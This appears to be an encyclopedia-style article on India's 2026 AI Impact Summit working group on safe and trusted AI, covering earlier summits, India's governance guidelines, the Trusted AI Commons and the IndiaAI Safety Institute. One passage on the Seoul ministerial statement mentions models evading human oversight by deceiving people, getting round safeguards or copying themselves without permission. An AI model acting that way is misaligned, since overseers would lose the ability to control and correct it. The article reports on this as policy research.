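# The Safe and Trusted AI working group of the India AI Impact Summit 2026

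## The AI summits before New Delhi and the working group's task

The Safe and Trusted AI working group was one of seven groups that prepared the India AI Impact Summit, which India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series of global meetings on artificial intelligence, after Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025). It was the first held in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the group. The group produced a plan for the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary shared repository of tools for testing AI, and a guidance note on what national AI policies should cover.

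The summit series began as a forum on the dangers of the most capable AI models, and observers disagree about whether New Delhi dropped that subject. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, the non-binding text that governments endorsed at the summit. Ravindran rejects critics' conclusion that the summit dropped the subject. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran 2026), an interview four months after the summit, he estimated that more than 60 percent of its events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", and he argued that a summit in the Global South should not open with existential risk. The figure is rough, and it counts a panel on access to computing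 power as much as a panel on dangerous capabilities. A better test is to compare New Delhi with the commitments made at earlier summits, which were more limited than later commentary often implies.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including India, Brazil, Japan, the United States and China, agreed to the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as did the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers everyday harms such as bias and loss of privacy, but its distinctive part concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories thought that someone might deliberately misuse such models, or that people might lose control of a system that does not behave as they intended. They thought "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible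 and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The countries that signed the declaration made modest commitments. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies at home, including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. These policies could differ according to each country's laws and circumstances. The signatories also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. They set no deadlines apart from a plan to meet again in 2024. The declaration also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, so development was on the agenda from the start, though as a low priority.

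Government testing of new models before release, probably the best-known promise from Bletchley, comes from a separate paper with far fewer parties. The session that led to the paper, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), brought together ten countries, the EU and ten companies or laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The countries included Japan but not India or Brazil. Singh and colleagues write that countries and companies agreed to state-led testing before deployment. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a survey from an Indian defence think tank, says the companies agreed to give government agencies early access to their models.

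The wording is looser than either account. Participants acknowledged that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries, and they planned to share results, where they safely could, with the countries where a model would be in use. The plan to share results was the part relevant to India, which relies largely on frontier models from abroad. No company promised in that text to hold a model back until a government had examined it. The firmest step was Britain's launch of an AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

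Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as lead author. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit, and the report is now called the International AI Safety Report.

### Seoul, 2024

The Seoul summit produced two political texts, and India signed only the second. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full with its companion texts. The leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes and, in an annex, stated an ambition to link such bodies in an international network. The next day ministers from twenty-seven countries, including India, and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The UK government's *New commitment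 to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories. Singh and colleagues list India among Seoul's notable omissions, which is correct only for the leaders' text.

The difference matters because the ministers were more specific about frontier risk. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Neither Singh and colleagues nor MP-IDSA mentions any such proposals in their accounts of Paris, which suggests but does not prove that governments never finished them.

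Of the three countries that later led the working group, Japan joined all of these government texts from Bletchley and Seoul, India joined the Bletchley Declaration and the ministerial statement, and Brazil joined only the Bletchley Declaration.

On paper, companies went further than governments. Sixteen of them, none Indian, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them all, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China.

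The full text of the commitments is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In outline, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It then sets out which safeguards will keep a model below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard is good enough, the company undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". For example, a hypothetical company might set its threshold at a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. If tests found that ability, the company would have to add protections that reliably blocked such help, or keep the model off the market.

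Each company sets its own threshold, though, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and MP-IDSA notes that a company faces no penalty for breaking its commitments. A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and the commitments name home governments as recipients of details that companies will not publish. The government of a country where no signatory is based, such as India, has no comparable role, however many of its citizens use the models.

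The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories up to February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counts four companies that joined the original sixteen and twelve that have published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covers AI running on devices. Neither count is dated, so some of the six may have published since. Even so, most signatories carried out the voluntary pledge in some form, which is a better record than that of the governments' thresholds.

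### Paris, 2025

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The summit's statement covered a broader range of topics than the earlier ones but had less on frontier risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that its priorities included making AI accessible to narrow the digital divide between rich and developing countries, and ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Singh and colleagues count fifteen references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, fourteen in the Seoul Declaration and six in the Paris statement. Word counts are a crude measure, but MP-IDSA reads the Paris summit the same way and credits France with steering the series away from its safety agenda.

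Fifty-seven or fifty-eight states endorsed the statement (Singh and colleagues give both numbers), along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. British officials objected that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The United States gave no official reason, but commentators infer one from a speech in which Vice President J.D. Vance warned that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. Britain apparently found the statement too weak, while the United States found its direction too restrictive, so their refusals are weak evidence of how much the text addressed safety.

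### Three sutras and seven chakras

The turn towards access and development was thus under way before India took over as host. India gave it a structure. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the Indian government's own guide, sets out three guiding principles, or "sutras" (a Sanskrit word for a concise aphorism): People, Planet and Progress. Beneath them came seven "chakras", after the energy centres of the body in Indian philosophy. Each chakra was both a theme and a working group, with an Indian at its head and one or two foreign governments as co-chairs. MP-IDSA lists the leadership:

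| Chakra | Indian chair | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Chairman, All India Council for Technical Education | Philippines, Rwanda |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Secretary, Department for Empowerment of Persons with Disabilities | Switzerland, Nigeria |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Head, Department of Data Science and AI, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Secretary, Ministry of Power | France |
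| Science | Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore |
| Democratising AI Resources | Secretary, Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation | Egypt, Kenya |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog (a government think tank) | Netherlands, Indonesia |

Safe and Trusted AI is the only chakra in the list whose chair held a university post rather than one in a government body, but Ravindran had led the committee that drafted India's national AI governance guidelines. Some pages list him as chair and others as co-chair, probably because of the official titles. On its *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* page, IndiaAI calls the Indian head of that group "India Co-Chair" and the two foreign governments "Country Co-Chairs".

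The programme of the group's December meeting names Japan's co-chair, Yoichi Iida. Ravindran refers to Brazil's co-chair, a diplomat, as Ambassador Garcia. He said the three co-chairs disagreed only about mechanisms and wording, never about what the group should produce, and agreed from the outset that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI. He also said that the group's members were all countries and international organisations, with no companies among them. The official figure of 112 countries and international organisations, which a MeitY director gave in December 2025, refers to participation in the working groups generally, not to attendance at this one.

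### The mandate and the Chennai conclave

The Press Information Bureau describes the group's task as strengthening governance capacity and "enabling shared learning across countries". MP-IDSA describes the aim more concretely, as giving every country, whatever its wealth, access to tools such as bias detection and testing protocols. Neither description mentions severe-risk thresholds or the testing of frontier models before release. The group set out to help governments assess the AI they import. That need was a gap in the Bletchley and Seoul arrangements, but meeting it is a different task from restraining developers. Some outsiders thought the remit was narrow even for that purpose. *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that technical tools will not do much without legal and social institutions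 around them.

The group's main public event before the summit was a conclave at IIT Madras in Chennai. It opened on the evening of 10 December 2025, and the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced a full day of sessions and a closed-door working group meeting for 11 December. The day had two subjects, according to *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, the programme from the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI).

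One subject was whether countries needed and wanted a shared repository for AI safety, then called the AI Safety Commons. It would hold datasets, benchmarks, software tools, best practices and governance protocols, with a focus on the Global South. Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, an industry-backed body that maintains AI benchmarks, gave the keynote. The other subject was how to turn governance principles into rules and routines that work in developing countries, since many governments had adopted principles but far fewer had a way to apply them.

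Each subject had a public panel and a closed roundtable, with about twenty people attending the roundtable in person and others online. The provisional list of panellists included people from Microsoft, Infosys, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Companies were not members of the working group, but it heard their views while choosing its deliverables. Ravindran recalls that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the repository.

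Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* lists another session in the city on 10 January 2026, five weeks before the summit opened. It doesn't name the group, but it was most likely Ravindran's.

### What a working group's output is worth

At the conclave, the MeitY director Mohammad Y Safirulla said that the group's discussions would feed into the Leaders' Declaration (IIT Madras, 2025). The group also issued work under its own name, which has a lower standing. Ninety-two countries, the EU and one UN agency endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the summit's collective political text. Twenty-two countries endorsed the guidance note, so most governments that signed the declaration did not endorse the note. Neither document creates a legal duty. Ravindran told Singh that almost none of the countries that supported the note would have done so if it had prescribed anything.

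## How India combines law with technical tools, and the Trusted AI Commons

Ravindran had recently done a similar job in India. In July 2025 MeitY set up a committee, chaired by him, to write a national framework, and the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues 2025) appeared that November. The committee worked from an earlier draft that had received more than 2,500 public comments. Its guidelines are recommendations without legal force, but they explain much of what the working group later offered other countries. They favour voluntary promises from companies over new law and rely on technical tools for part of a regulator's work.

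### Seven principles and no separate AI law

The committee adapted its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are different from the summit's three sutras. The seven are "trust is the foundation," "people first," "innovation over restraint," "fairness and equity," "accountability," "understandable by design," and "safety, resilience and sustainability." "People first" means, among other things, that humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible. "Understandable by design" means that users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.

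Almost any government could endorse six of the seven principles. The distinctive one is innovation over restraint, under which "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint" if all else is equal. All else is seldom equal, so the principle alone rarely settles a case. Its influence is clearer in the committee's advice that regulators should avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they find them necessary.

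The committee thinks India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws already cover many of the harms. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) may break the Information Technology Act or the criminal code. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent comes under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. But Parliament had passed the data protection act in August 2023, and it still had no implementing rules when the committee wrote. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and its category of "intermediary" includes telecom companies, search engines and even cyber cafes. It is unclear how that category applies to a system that writes its own content, and the committee wants an amendment to clarify this.

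The committee also gives an example of a legal gap that only a close reading would find. India bans the use of prenatal scans to select a child's sex. An AI model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee asks the government to review the ban with such models in mind.

Where the law sets no specific requirements, the committee turns to voluntary codes, technical standards and self-certification. Companies that adopt them might get government endorsement, technical help or access to a regulatory sandbox, where they can test products with some legal immunity. Regulators could later make some of the measures compulsory. These incentives probably matter more to an Indian start-up than to a large foreign developer, which has less need of the Indian government's endorsement.

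India's general policy is to regulate uses of AI through the authority for each sector and to leave the underlying technology alone. This policy affects even how the committee treats loss of control, one of its six main categories of risk. The committee recommends human review at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for human review, as in high-speed trading. These precautions apply to whoever uses a system. The committee does not propose thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments, at which a developer would stop building a model.

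### Building legal rules into software

Technical controls are supposed to provide some of the enforcement that voluntary measures lack. The committee defines a techno-legal approach as one that embeds legal requirements in a system's design, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". A mechanical equivalent is a car that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt, which makes the seat-belt law hard to break.

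The office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, developed the idea in a white paper released on 23 January 2026, a few weeks before the summit (IANS, *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*). The office proposed no standalone AI law (Bansal, 2026, *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*) and wanted governance to operate inside AI systems. According to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), it argued that traditional "command-and-control" law alone cannot cope with systems that adapt, spread quickly and cross borders.

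AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*, a law firm's digest, lists the four foundations of the scheme: standardised automated checks, audit trails that make accountability measurable, low-cost compliance through public digital infrastructure, and readiness for future change. The controls apply at five stages of an AI system's life, starting with data collection. In a statement that Public TV quotes, Sood includes "legal, technical, and institutional safeguards" in the approach, so his version covers more than software.

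Ravindran's committee illustrates the approach with the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data by permission that began in finance and uses a digital token to carry a person's consent. If a developer wanted hospital scans to train a diagnostic model, a version of DEPA for AI training would check for the patients' permission before the scans reached the model, and would keep a record for auditors to inspect. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reports that MeitY's secretary later launched a handbook on DEPA for AI training on 31 October 2026.

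The committee acknowledges that privacy-enhancing technology can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that DEPA has little bearing on what happens after training. A model trained entirely on scans that patients agreed to share can still misdiagnose them. More generally, technical enforcement suits consent because a machine can check whether a valid token is present, but it is less suited to deciding whether a hiring model discriminates unlawfully. That depends on which groups are compared and which differences an employer can justify. Software can calculate the differences, but a person still has to decide which ones the law forbids.

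### A deepfake, step by step

In February 2026, India amended its IT Rules, the regulations that govern online platforms, to address synthetic content, such as a fabricated video of a bank manager admitting to taking bribes. *Artificial intelligence in 2026*, a survey of trends by the law firm Clifford Chance, summarises the changes as labelling requirements for synthetic content and targeted takedown duties for platforms.

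Technical safeguards start when the forger generates the video. The software can add a watermark that other programs can detect, or attach a record of the file's origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body, maintains a standard for such records. If the mark survives, a platform with the right software can recognise the video as AI-generated. But Ravindran's committee warns that malicious actors can bypass these safeguards. The forger might pick a model that adds no mark, or film the video playing on a screen, so that the new file lacks the attached record. Marking works best on the people regulators are least worried about, such as an advertiser with nothing to hide, who will usually leave the mark in place.

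Once the video is online, the labelling requirement helps only if someone recognises the video as synthetic. If it carries no mark, the platform has to rely on detection software, which estimates a probability. Wherever the platform sets the cut-off, some forgeries will get through and some genuine recordings will be labelled synthetic, which would help a manager who really had taken bribes. Even a correct label shows only that AI made the video. Obvious satire would carry the same label as the forgery, and the law is needed to distinguish them.

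The manager can now complain to the platform. According to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, the 2021 rules give platforms 24 hours to resolve a complaint about distorted or artificial images that affect the victim. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer with the same title as the committee's document, refers to "expedited takedown timelines" under the 2021 rules and the 2026 amendment together, so the limit for a particular case may now be shorter. The manager can also report the crime through a national portal or telephone line. But these remedies come after publication, and a day is long enough for a video to spread through private message groups that no complaint to the platform will reach. With short deadlines, a platform that risks prosecution for acting too slowly also has a reason to remove a video before checking it, even when the video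 is satire or real evidence.

A platform that neglects its duties can face legal action. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries that merely carry other people's material, but the committee thinks this immunity would not cover many AI systems that generate or modify content. It leaves open how much of the liability should fall on the model's developer. The forger can face charges under the criminal code if the police can find them. Forensic tools may trace a video to a particular model, but investigators would probably need records of the model's users to find the person who made the video. The committee lists the risk to citizens' privacy among the drawbacks of tracing.

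In ordinary cases the technical and legal measures work together, because people can identify a fake video by its watermark and file a complaint to have it removed. Both measures are weakest against a forger careful enough to avoid the watermark, who will probably hide their identity as well. The committee knows that the tools are unfinished. It wants an expert group to develop global standards for content authentication and test them rigorously, and the government is paying institutions such as the IITs to build deepfake detectors.

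### What the Trusted AI Commons contains

A techno-legal policy depends on a government having access to the tools, which many lack. The working group designed the Trusted AI Commons for those governments. According to Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR), a think tank in Kochi, the framework document for the Commons addresses the gap between principles and practice that the Chennai conclave discussed, as well as the uneven distribution of money, technical support and capable institutions among countries.

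The remedy is an open repository of tools for evaluation and auditing, benchmarks, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). It is "federated", which normally means that material can stay with the bodies that maintain it while users find it through a shared system. Anyone may use it, though the designers had countries with few resources in mind. A government can adapt a tool and apply it under its own laws without accepting anyone else's model of regulation.

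India hosts a small secretariat. An informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteer networks contribute the material. Joining creates no compliance duties or liability.

Such a light structure is easy to join but may be hard to maintain. Software needs repairs, and benchmarks become less reliable because developers can train their models on the published questions, which raises scores without making the models safer. A small secretariat can hardly do this work alone, so it would need help from contributors. The large AI companies that backed the idea have the staff to do it, but if they did most of the work, governments would be checking the companies' products with tests the companies had supplied. Some tests could not go into an open repository. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might itself help someone build one.

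The Trusted AI Commons is also easy to confuse with another product of the summit, the Global AI Impact Commons, which collects successful uses of AI for other countries to copy. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (South Centre, 2026), a brief from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, lists them separately. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) appears to merge them, quoting an official's plan for a "repository of use cases" as if it described the Trusted AI Commons. The distinction matters because a library of tests for crop-advice applications bears on safety, while a library of the applications themselves mostly does not.

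### A new name, and who endorsed it

The project was still called the "AI Safety Commons" at the Chennai conclave in December, and neither the conclave's programme nor the summit material explains the change of name. The change fits the absence of the word "safety" from the New Delhi Declaration. The organisers may have wanted a name that more governments would accept, but this is a guess. The planned contents changed much less, with benchmarks and software tools listed in both December and February.

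Radhakrishnan reports that 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework by February 2026, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The United States had not endorsed it. The lists of endorsers may have been mixed up, because Radhakrishnan also gives 22 countries for the summit's charter on access to AI resources, and 20 countries plus UNICEF for an alliance on inclusion. If the names are right, Britain endorsed this voluntary framework a year after refusing to endorse the Paris statement. The American absence matters less for a repository than it would for a treaty, since American companies and researchers can contribute tools without their government's endorsement.

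### From framework to working repository

The first public effort to fill the repository came during the summit. On 17 February the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, held a session with Mozilla, Mistral AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the summit's organisers and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open-source safety tools. Ravindran was on the panel. The hosts compared the tools they wanted with the free antivirus software of early personal computing, which let people without technical training protect their computers. They invited developers everywhere to submit open-source tools for testing and monitoring AI by 31 March 2026.

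Selected tools would go into the OECD's existing catalogue and would also "inform" the Commons. The most convincing reason for a second collection is to add local material. A bias test built around American racial categories will not detect discrimination by caste, and Ravindran's committee had already said that developers cannot judge fairness in India without representative Indian datasets. An open call to the world's programmers may not produce many of these datasets, because someone has to collect them for each language and the call offered publicity rather than money.

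During the summit, the OECD described the Commons as "upcoming". In May, South Centre was still writing about the framework rather than a working platform. According to a summary of Ravindran's remarks from June, India was preparing to host the repository. It is unclear whether governments could use the Commons by late 2026.

The working group also produced a non-prescriptive Guidance Note on AI Governance, which IndiaAI's official list, *Key Outcomes*, presents as a separate document. The note seems to rank below the Commons. South Centre lists the Commons framework, but not the guidance note, among the documents that the declaration "takes note of".

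### Can a repository make AI safer?

Critics point out that the Commons is a repository of tools and does not audit companies. Radhakrishnan warns that without a binding agreement to audit systems in actual use, it may not lead to AI that people can trust. A company can ignore the tools, or use them and not disclose bad results.

Basu also offers a diplomatic explanation for the choice of a repository. India has promoted similar collections before: one on digital public infrastructure during its G20 presidency, and a portal for cybersecurity cooperation at the United Nations. These collections strengthen India's claim to lead the Global South without forcing it to take sides between the large powers. Basu finds the results so far modest and argues that a list of best practices is no substitute for technology transfer or funding, and that each entry should set out the criticisms of a practice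 as well as its benefits. The Commons could easily meet that last demand. The OECD catalogue already lets users report their experience with a tool, and the Commons could require such reports to cover what the tool missed.

Defenders start by pointing out how little capacity many governments have. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, argued that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Radhakrishnan accepts much of this and gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania using shared benchmarks to check whether a system their governments want to buy is fair. Ravindran's committee found that even in India, officials often lack the technical grounding to evaluate AI purchases.

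Whether a test affects a decision depends largely on who is doing the testing. For example, a ministry buying software to rank applicants for a welfare benefit needs a suitable test, data that reflects its own citizens, some computing power and someone who can interpret the results. The Commons could supply the test and perhaps the data. The ministry can act on a bad result without an audit law by refusing to buy the software, so a free benchmark could change its decision.

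If a private bank uses similar software to rank loan applicants, the regulator can download the same benchmark, but it can't test the bank's software with it unless the bank gives it access. Even then, a bad result changes nothing unless the regulator can order a correction. The critics are right about this case, which probably covers most of the AI that people encounter. Ravindran's committee took much the same view of DEPA and wanted it used alongside algorithmic audits, transparency requirements and binding rules for high-risk sectors. A country that takes tools from the Commons has to provide its own audits, requirements and rules.

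## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and its international links

India's governance guidelines make the IndiaAI Safety Institute responsible for giving regulators technical advice, which they would need, for example, to test a bank's loan software. The government announced the institute in January 2025. Its status is still unclear, because in October 2026 a senior official spoke of its formal constitution as a future event.

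### From a parliamentary question to an announcement

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) surveyed other countries' approaches and considered whether India needed its own institute. By December that year MeitY had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about what an Indian institute should do and how it should work. Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members.

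MeitY's written reply of 20 December 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answers neither question. It mentions the consultation but mostly describes other work of the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that funds computing power, training, start-ups and safety research.

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute six weeks later, on 30 January 2025. It was a small part of the day's news, and most of The Week's (2025) account of the briefing covers a planned Indian AI model and the 18,693 specialised chips the government had secured for developers. Vaishnaw said the institute would take a techno-legal approach. The ministry said the institute's purpose was to enable researchers and developers to make tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety, which sounds more like funding research than inspecting models.

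### The hub and its spokes

The official announcement, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), describes a "hub and spoke" model, with the institute as the hub and universities, research bodies and private companies as the spokes. The IndiaAI Mission "incubates" the institute, which presumably means housing and running it until it can operate independently. Organisations respond to public calls on set themes, and those the mission selects take up projects. The money comes from the mission's Safe and Trusted AI component, which is separate from the summit working group of the same name.

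The mission had chosen the first eight projects before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so the institute inherited them. MeitY's reply to O'Brien lists them. IIT Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is trying to reduce bias in healthcare systems, and IIT Roorkee is generating synthetic data to correct biased datasets. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for "participatory" audits of algorithms. The other four projects cover privacy, explanations of AI decisions, fairness tests and risk assessment for large language models. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, is a partner in three of the eight, so their results could be used in official standards.

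A second call added deepfake detection, watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and stress testing. Thirteen projects were in place by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). If the first eight projects were all still running, the second call had added five.

The design is inexpensive and makes sense for a country whose AI researchers already work in universities. But research grants end with their projects, and testing has to start again whenever a developer releases a new model, so someone at the hub has to maintain the tools and run them.

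### What the guidelines expect of it

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* settle O'Brien's first question in practice by giving the institute an advisory role and leaving enforcement to the regulators for each sector. The government's summary of the guidelines says the institute should do research, draft standards with accompanying metrics and test methods, advise regulators and industry, and work with foreign counterparts. The summary also asks the government to provide "adequate resources".

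The guidelines also recommended a high-level group of ministries to coordinate AI policy. MeitY set up that group in April 2026, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. The policymaking body was therefore formally established before the body meant to give it technical advice.

### The institute in late 2026

Official descriptions contradict each other on whether the institute has been established. A government reply to parliament in 2025, summarised in The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*, says that India "has established" it. The official summary of the guidelines from February 2026 lists it among the new institutions they recommend establishing. A month later, New India Samachar described it as already at work. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that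 the number of projects would grow after the institute was formally constituted. The week before, Hindustan Times had published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

The institute is most likely a grant programme run by the mission's own staff rather than a separate organisation. None of these official descriptions includes a director's name or staff numbers. In June 2026, Saurabh Vijay became the mission's chief executive and Shrivastava took up his post, according to *Saurabh Vijay Takes Charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission, Driving AI Ecosystem* (2026).

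The institute's budget is equally hard to isolate. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the whole mission in 2025–26 and later cut the estimate to 8 billion. The government set aside 10 billion for the following year. These sums cover all the mission's work, including computing and training, and the figures have no separate line for the institute.

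The institute also does not appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model or obtained special access to one. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told the October conference that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". His university runs one of the institute's projects, so he is hardly a hostile outsider, but the claim is probably too sweeping. The Indian data company Karya had already worked with Microsoft Research and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on Samiksha, a set of evaluations that take local context into account. But Vatsa was partly complaining about a lack of benchmarks developed independently in India, so a project with Microsoft might not satisfy him.

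Like the IndiaAI Safety Institute, the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model from a company, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The two differ mostly in staff and funding. The British institute has its own management inside a government department, and in 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, roughly what India expected to spend on its entire AI mission in 2025–26. Developers have let the British institute test some frontier models before release, and it has published results.

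India's institute might gain a firmer legal basis if the government regulates AI more directly. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### The government network, without India

The network that grew out of the Seoul summit began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but does not list India.

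At a summit event in New Delhi, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said he thought his country was the network's only member from the Global South. He was right unless one counts Singapore, which belongs to the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations but is among the world's richest countries. Kenya's part in the network's work may be limited. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine members whose representatives met in Vancouver in 2025, and Kenya is the only member not on the list.

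Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute*, which made the case for an Indian institute, expected India to act as a bridge between developed and developing countries within this network. It is unclear why India stayed outside the network. India did not join the leaders' text at Seoul, but neither did Kenya, which is a member. The lack of a formally constituted institute may have contributed, but it can't be an absolute bar, since the EU participates through the European Commission.

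In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which was also dropped from the Trusted AI Commons. According to a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Britain became coordinator. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that participants in San Diego reached a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated evaluations, and that discussions would continue at the India AI Impact Summit. India hosted those discussions although it was not a member of the network.

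Members also test models together. Singapore led one exercise in which they gave two models prompts in ten languages, to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. One of the ten languages was Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak. An institute that intends to specialise in Indian languages would have had a lot to contribute, and it would have learned how other institutes run such tests.

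### A second network for the Global South

On 20 February 2026, research and civil society organisations launched their own network at the summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises and transcribes the launch, where speakers called the network the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, Ravindran's Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the International Innovation Corps and ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute.

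Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Local organisations could meanwhile find problems that laboratory tests miss. She announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for multilingual AI
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve the reporting of incidents
- guidance for governments buying AI systems
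- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools help doctors and other clinicians

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi. A pregnant woman messages an AI health adviser to say that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic. The literal English translation of her message is "I have thrown away water". A model that works from this translation may miss the emergency, even if it has passed every English-language safety test.

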